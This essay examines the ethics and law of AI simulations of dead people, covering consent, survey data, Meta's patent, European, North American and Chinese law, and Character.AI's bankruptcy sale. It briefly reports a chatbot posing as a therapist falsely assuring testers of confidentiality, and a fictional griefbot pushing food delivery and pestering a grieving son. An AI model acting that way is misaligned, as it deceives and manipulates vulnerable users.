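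In the late seventeenth century, English judges developed the rule against perpetuities, which came to limit private control of property after death to the lifetimes of people already living plus 21 years. Lam puts this at about a century in practice. Charitable trusts can last indefinitely. In 1995 Delaware abolished the rule for everything except land, and other American states followed to attract wealthy customers. A family trust there can now carry out its founder's instructions for ever, including conditions descendants must meet to receive money.

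### When the output is only advice

Most of these objections are about power, and a model that only gives advice has no control over land or votes. The trustees can consider its advice and still sell the meadow.

Jefferson considered a similar defence of old laws, that each generation is free because it can repeal them. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation make repeal difficult, and that a law with an expiry date "is much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". Trustees who want to reject a model's advice face milder obstacles. The model might advise against a plan in the founder's own voice, with her favourite phrases, in front of donors who knew her. If the trustees have to overrule it at every meeting, they may start to avoid decisions she would seem to dislike. An expiry date would help them too. After 19 years, for example, the charity could stop asking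 the model for new opinions and keep only a searchable copy of the emails the founder had agreed to share.

Lam's complaint that the dead are "perpetually underinformed" also applies to advice. The trustees could give the model the current price of solar power and data on the decline of skylarks, but its answers would then be guesses at views she never formed, like those of a griefbot that keeps developing. They would do better to ask what she valued about the meadow, read the emails in which she explained it, and decide for themselves how her reasons apply to the present facts.

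A will can also make a model's advice binding. The woman might have left the meadow on condition that the trustees follow the model's recommendations. The objections to rule by the dead would then apply more strongly than they do to an ordinary trust. A founder who requires her heirs to marry within her faith at least knows what she is demanding, but the woman would have bound her trustees to instructions that did not yet exist. A court could reasonably enforce the terms she wrote and treat the model's answers only as evidence of what she meant.

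## Consent given in advance and the law on data of the dead

If the woman had required her trustees to follow a model of her, she would at least have agreed to the model. But she might have signed years before anyone switched it on, without knowing what it would be able to do. Her archive also includes thousands of emails from people who never agreed to have them used this way.

### Why this consent is hard to give

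Doctors and researchers normally treat consent as valid only if the person is competent, understands what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. Research participants can usually also withdraw later. The woman could easily be competent and under no pressure when she signed, but the requirements of understanding and withdrawal are harder to meet.

Suppose a woman told her children in 2015 that they could do what they liked with her email after she died. She probably pictured them reading it, and perhaps quoting it at her funeral. Spitale and Germani observe that someone might be happy for their family to read their diary after their death, but not for an AI to generate new statements from it in their name. The woman's remark gave her children permission to read her email, but they can only guess whether she would also have let them use it for a chatbot, and they may be tempted to assume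 the answer they prefer.

A person who dislikes what her digital twin writes can close the account while she is well, but not once she has died or lost capacity. Deletion can be difficult even for the living. A company can delete a model that it fine-tuned on her email alone, but if it has also used her email to train a general model, it has to remove the influence of her email from that model too. *Towards Post-mortem Data Management Principles for Generative AI* (Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) cites draft guidance from the British data protection regulator under which a deletion request may require a company to retrain such a model or scrap it.

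She could appoint someone to withdraw consent on her behalf. Her daughter would be an obvious choice, but if the daughter had come to rely on talking to the simulation, she might be especially reluctant to switch it off.

An archive also contains information about other people, whose consent is a separate problem. Suppose the woman's sister wrote to her for years about an unhappy marriage. The woman can decide what happens to her own words, but she can't consent for her sister. Removing the sister's emails would not fully protect the sister, because a reply such as "you were right to leave him" would still reveal the secret. It would also make many of the woman's replies unintelligible. A system could read the sister's messages for context and never quote them, but the sister would have to trust it without having been asked for her consent.

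### Broad, renewed and binding consent

Biobanks, which store tissue and health data for research, have long had to ask people to agree to uses that nobody has thought of yet. Many use broad consent, in which the donor agrees to future research in general and an ethics committee decides whether each new study is acceptable. This works because the donor is trusting a procedure. A family that builds a griefbot usually has no committee, and a griefbot, unlike a tissue sample, speaks in the dead person's name. Biobanks are also an imperfect guide to what should happen after death, since *A survey of individuals willingness to share real world data postmortem* describes their consent practices for the dead as generally incomplete or out of date.

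Another approach is to renew consent as the technology changes, which some biobanks do through a website where donors can revise their choices. The woman's software could show her a few sample answers every year and ask whether she still wanted it to speak for her, so that she would be judging something she had seen. Some people would click "yes" each year without reading, and the renewals would stop when she lost capacity. But the date of her last renewal would help establish what she had agreed to. If she last renewed in 2026, when the system only quoted her emails, it would be unreasonable to treat that as permission for video calls in 2035.

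She might also want to bind herself. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Psychiatrists call this kind of agreement a Ulysses contract. While well, someone with bipolar disorder may ask for hospital treatment during a future manic episode, even if they refuse it then. Once they recover, they can say whether they are glad they were treated, and change the contract if they are not.

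A woman who expected to develop dementia could similarly instruct her doctors to follow her model's answers over her later objections. This would be much harder to defend than the psychiatric contract, because she would not recover to review it. She would also be binding herself to answers she had never seen, whereas the psychiatric patient asked for a particular treatment. If she changed her mind while still competent, she should be able to cancel the instruction, just as she could rewrite her will.

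Refusing in advance is easier than consenting, because someone who doesn't want to be imitated doesn't need to know how the imitation will work. In *Governing Ghostbots*, Harbinja, Edwards and McVey (2023) propose an enforceable "do not bot me" clause that people could put in their wills. One practical weakness is that the clause may be read too late. A grieving son with his mother's messages on his phone can describe her to a chatbot on the evening she dies, before anyone opens the will.

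A refusal can also cover too much. If the woman wrote that no AI may ever use her email, she would rule out the search that could find her views on feeding tubes. She could avoid this by saying that her doctors may search her email and read the results, but nobody may use it to generate new text as her.

### Meta's patent

In December 2025 the US patent office granted Meta a patent on a language model that simulates a social media user who is taking a long break or has died. Fortune (2026) reports that the model would draw on the person's comments, likes and other content to respond to other users, and that the patent also refers to simulated audio and video calls. According to the law firm Lerner David's *AI to Die for*, the training data would include the person's activity outside social media. The actions the model could take for the person include "going to an event". Meta told reporters,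 "We have no plans to move forward with this example," according to Futurism.

The patent is still useful as an example because it combines several things that a user might want to decide separately. Adewuyi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the Threshold of Personhood, Death, and Grieving*, argues that ethical use would require consent to each of three:

- collecting the person's data
- continuing their online activity while they are away or after they die
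- using their data to train other AI models that the company has not yet released

Adewuyi thinks a blanket agreement would be inadequate, since agreeing to one of these does not mean agreeing to the rest. The second should probably be split further, into consent for temporary illness and consent for after death. A woman who is ill for six months might like a simulation to answer her birthday messages, because she can delete anything embarrassing when she returns. After her death, nobody could correct it with the same authority. That makes four yes-or-no decisions with sixteen possible combinations, which a single "I agree" button cannot record.

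Adewuyi also complains that the patent mentions a third-party system without identifying the third party or explaining how it would use the data. A patent describes an invention, so the omission is unsurprising, but a consent form would have to include this information. Even a perfect form would record the consent only of the person being simulated, not of the friends who would receive the comments and calls.

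### Donor, recipient and interactant

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, distinguish three roles. The data donor is the person whose records go into the simulation, whether or not they agreed. The data recipient is the person who holds those records after the donor's death, usually because they received messages from the donor. The service interactant is the person meant to talk to the simulation. A granddaughter who uploads her grandmother's texts and then chats with the bot is both recipient and interactant.

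Their fictional examples show how each role can go wrong. In one, Bianca makes a free bot of her grandmother Laura, who died before such services were widely known. While Bianca is cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, the bot suggests that she order it from a delivery company. Bianca feels that she has disrespected Laura and wants to say goodbye to the bot properly, but the app lets her delete only her own account. Laura might well have been happy for Bianca to have a talking portrait of her, but that would not have been consent to its being used to sell takeaway food.

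In another example, the donor agrees to everything, but the arrangement causes problems for his children. Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly builds a bot of himself for his family. After the funeral his son Simon ignores the invitation to talk to it, and the service sends him a stream of reminders, some written by the bot. His daughter Rebecca finds the bot comforting at first and then exhausting. The company refuses her request to deactivate it because Henry has prepaid for twenty years.

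Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose a principle of mutual consent for cases like Henry's. Both the donor and the interactant should agree, and the interactant should agree before the service first contacts them. They also recommend that only adults be able to use these services, that interactants be able to leave at any time, and that bots of private individuals be kept off social media. The last recommendation would rule out what Meta's patent describes.

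Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska are less strict about the donor's consent than the word "mutual" suggests. The philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi wanted to ban people from recreating relatives and friends who had not consented, but Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban is unworkable, partly because a company could not easily verify a dead person's consent. They suggest that the service instead prompt the recipient to consider the donor's wishes, for instance by asking whether the two ever discussed how the donor wanted to be remembered. This may make some people stop and think, but the only person answering has already decided they want the bot, and nothing happens if the answer is no.

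A company could do somewhat better if, at a minimum, it declined to simulate anyone who had recorded a refusal. If a register of refusals existed, the company could check it without having to verify anyone's consent. OpenAI's 2023 policy instead required a chatbot that simulated a private individual either to have that person's explicit consent or to carry a clear label such as "simulated". A label helps the interactant but does not protect a donor who did not want to be simulated. OpenAI also could not enforce the policy beyond its own models. When it cut off Project December, a service that simulates the dead, the service continued with other technology.

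### Conditions for an acceptable digital ghost

Spitale and Germani set a higher standard. They classify these systems along nine dimensions, including when the simulation was made, who controls it and how much it can do on its own, and say which choices they find acceptable on each. The donor should have decided to create the simulation while alive, as people do when they write a will, and it should use only data the donor provided for that purpose. Every user should opt in and be reminded that the simulation is artificial. It should be private and serve remembrance or grief support. Heirs or the estate should be able to change it, pause it or retire it permanently, with any company acting only as a custodian. The simulation should not invent memories or develop beyond the limits the donor set.

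A simulation that met all of these conditions would avoid most of the harms in Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's stories, but it would be of little use as a representative. Spitale and Germani object to "invasive mining of private archives", yet the most informative evidence about a person is often something they wrote with no thought of being simulated, such as Mrs P's remark about the pillow. Material that people record for their own memorial is more likely to show them as they want their family to remember them. Requiring consent can therefore exclude the most candid evidence. A donor can reduce this problem by reading through her old messages while she is well and choosing which ones the system may use, though she may remove the ones she finds unflattering.

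They also want permission from "every party implicated". If that includes everyone who wrote to the donor, almost no email archive would qualify, because some of the correspondents will also be dead. A more practical rule would be to ask the few people whose private lives the archive describes in detail, and to keep everyone else's messages out of the answers.

Control by heirs is a sensible way to prevent a case like Rebecca's, but it assumes that the heirs agree and will act in the donor's interests. Spitale and Germani report that fans made an unauthorized avatar of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, and that his outraged parents said the video "exposed scars". His parents were protecting him from strangers, but a donor may want to keep her records from her own family, so she should be able to name someone else to control them.

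### What people say they would accept

In an online experiment in August 2023, 222 American adults read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from the texts, recordings and images she left behind. Participants rated how socially acceptable this would be when nobody knew what Catherine had wanted, and again when her parents had agreed to it. Then half the participants learned that Catherine had agreed to it before she died, and the other half learned that she had refused.

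| What participants knew | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes were unknown | 11% |
| Her wishes were unknown, but her parents agreed | 27% |
| Catherine had agreed | 58% |
| Catherine had refused | 3% |

Her own wishes made far more difference than her parents' permission, but about four in ten of those who learned that she had agreed still did not find the android acceptable. The sample was small, and an android that friends order from a company may seem stranger than a text chatbot that a widow sets up at home, so the ranking of the four situations is probably more reliable than the percentages.

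When participants imagined being Catherine, 59 per cent opposed their friends recreating them and 28 per cent would agree to it. These views matter because most people leave no instructions, so the law or a company's policy has to set a default. An opt-in rule forbids simulating a person who did not consent, while an opt-out rule lets anyone simulate a person who did not refuse.

A simple model published with the experiment shows why the choice between opt-in and opt-out matters. In the model, b is how much being simulated is worth to someone, which is negative if they dislike the idea, and e is the trouble of recording a decision. Under opt-in, people record their consent only if b is greater than e. Under opt-out, they record a refusal only if b is less than −e. Everyone whose b lies between −e and e stays silent under both rules, so the default determines whether they count as consenting.

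Suppose that half of the people with a view never record it. Out of 100 people like those in the survey, opt-in would leave 14 without a simulation they would have accepted, while opt-out would allow others to simulate about 30 who were against it. The second mistake is also arguably worse, since it does something to people against their wishes. Opt-in does better in the model when most people object, but this assumes that relatives gain little from simulating someone who would have disliked it. A lonely widower might gain a great deal from a simulation his wife would have hated. Opt-in is easier to defend if her wishes limit what he may do for comfort, rather than just being weighed against it.

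In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) found higher rates of consent, organ donation and transplantation where the law presumes consent than where people have to opt in. The main argument for presuming consent to organ donation is that other people live as a result, and this argument doesn't apply to griefbots because nobody's life depends on one.

A 2026 survey by Willful, a Canadian online estate planning company, asked a different question. CTV News' *AI ghosts are a tool of our age* reports that 75 per cent of the Canadians polled did not want their partner's memories and personality turned into a chatbot after death. In Ontario, 76 per cent were against it and only 6 per cent wanted to go on chatting with a digital version of a loved one, according to Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one*. These answers are about what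 people would want as mourners. They do not show how respondents would feel about being simulated themselves, or whether a partner's consent would have changed their minds.

Empathy, a company that sells bereavement support, surveyed 6,002 bereaved adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. Eighty per cent said that consent should be required before anyone uses a person's voice, likeness or data. But few people seem to act on that principle for themselves. *Digital Remains and Post-mortem Privacy in the UK*, a survey of 1,766 British adults by Harbinja, Morse and Edwards, found that people wanted control over what they leave online but seldom knew about or used existing tools. Lawyers and other practitioners who might advise them may not help much, since *Post-mortem privacy and digital legacy*, a British interview study, found an "overwhelming lack of awareness" among practitioners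 as well as users.

### The law in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets living people see, correct and delete data that organizations hold about them. Its Recital 27 excludes dead people's data, as Spitale and Germani note, but lets member states make their own rules for it.

Since 2016, people in France have been able to leave directions on whether to keep, erase or pass on their data after death, and they can change these at any time. Directions given to a particular company require the person's specific consent, and accepting the company's general terms of use is not enough. Italy and Spain passed rules in 2018 that give more power to survivors. Spanish relatives and heirs can ask a company to let them see, correct or delete a dead person's data, unless the person prohibited this. In Italy, people who have an interest of their own or family reasons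 that deserve protection can exercise the dead person's data rights, though the person can forbid this in writing for online services.

None of these countries wrote its rules with griefbots in mind. A right of access that helps a daughter recover photographs could also let her obtain the material for a simulation. In Spain, she would have that right if her mother left no instructions, so someone who does not want her children to have her data needs to say so.

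The EU's AI Act, which requires labels on deepfakes, may not help the dead either. The Act defines a deepfake as content resembling "existing persons", which Van Kempen and colleagues take to exclude imitations of dead people. A court could read the phrase more broadly, to mean real rather than invented people. Even if the Act applied, viewers would learn from the label that a video was artificial, but the dead person would have no say in whether it was made.

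Denmark's government proposed a more direct protection in 2025. Its amendment to copyright law would require consent before anyone shared a realistic digital imitation of a person's face or voice with the public, and the protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. The amendment would cover an avatar on television, but not a private chatbot on a widow's phone, which isn't shared with the public, or a plain-text imitation of someone's opinions, which doesn't imitate their face or voice.

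### The law in North America and China

Most American states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model law on what companies may hand over when someone dies. A choice the person made in a company's own online tool, such as Google's Inactive Account Manager, takes priority over a will, and a will takes priority over the company's terms of service. Executors generally cannot obtain the contents of emails unless the person agreed. A woman who wants her daughter to be able to search her email for evidence of her wishes should therefore record her consent in the tool, not only in her will. The law governs access to accounts and does not cover what the daughter does with messages already on her own phone.

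California and New York restrict digital replicas of the dead mainly to protect performers and other celebrities. A 2024 California law forbids using a replica of a dead person's voice or likeness in films and recordings without permission from whoever holds the rights. It applies for 70 years after death, and only to people whose identity had commercial value. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey see New York's 2021 law on replicas of dead celebrities as a sign that lawmakers are starting to care about dignity and privacy after death as well as money. If so, lawmakers have started with the people who need protection least, since actors have agents and estates that can object. A retired teacher with twenty years of email has neither, and California's law would not cover her because her identity had no commercial value.

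Canadian privacy law is unusual in protecting some data after death. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From mourning to machine*, it forbids companies for 20 years after a person dies from disclosing that person's information without consent. But it does not clearly prohibit a relative from giving the person's messages to a griefbot service. In 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-36, which would let Canadians ask companies to delete their data, but the bill's effect on the dead is unclear, according to *Now Toronto*.

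China's 2021 privacy law lets close relatives see, copy, correct and delete a dead person's data for the relatives' own legitimate purposes, unless the person arranged otherwise. Spain's approach is similar. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules on AI that imitates human companionship, including a ban on services that simulate the relatives of elderly users. The draft ban was meant to protect the users, and would have applied even if the dead relative had consented.

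### When the company is sold

Rebecca Nolan, a Canadian whose father died when she was 14, trained a bot on his recordings 15 years later for a radio documentary. She told CTV News that the voice-cloning company "now presumably owns a part of his voice". Her father had never dealt with the company and could not have known it would exist. If the company is sold, Nolan may not be able to object on his behalf.

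Character.AI, which lets users create and talk to chatbot characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The assets offered for sale included its AI models, training data and users' private conversations (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026). In November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the plan. According to the California attorney general, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), a buyer would get chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors, with each history linked to a user's profile. The buyer would also get the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

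Users had reason to expect their data to stay private. The attorneys general say that Character.AI had promised never to sell it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Jones reports that when consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." American bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would violate a company's privacy policy, but a judge can approve one after a hearing.

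Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Before the auction, scheduled for 1 December, the company had disclosed only one bidder, which had existed for a day when it made its offer.

Living users could ask Character.AI to delete their chats before the sale. Some of the 21 million account holders have presumably died, and only a relative who knew about the account and had the right to act could make that request for them. People who never used Character.AI can also be represented on it. Van Kempen and colleagues describe the case of Jennifer, a young woman who had been killed and whose likeness someone later used without consent for a chatbot on the site. The company acknowledged only after a public outcry that this broke its policies.

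A person who gives an archive to a company should therefore decide what happens to it if the company fails or is sold. The contract could, for example, require the company to delete the archive and any model trained on it before a sale. A bankruptcy court might not enforce such a term, and the woman would not be there to insist on it. She would be safer leaving the only full copy of her email with her daughter or a solicitor, and having them run the software on a computer they control.
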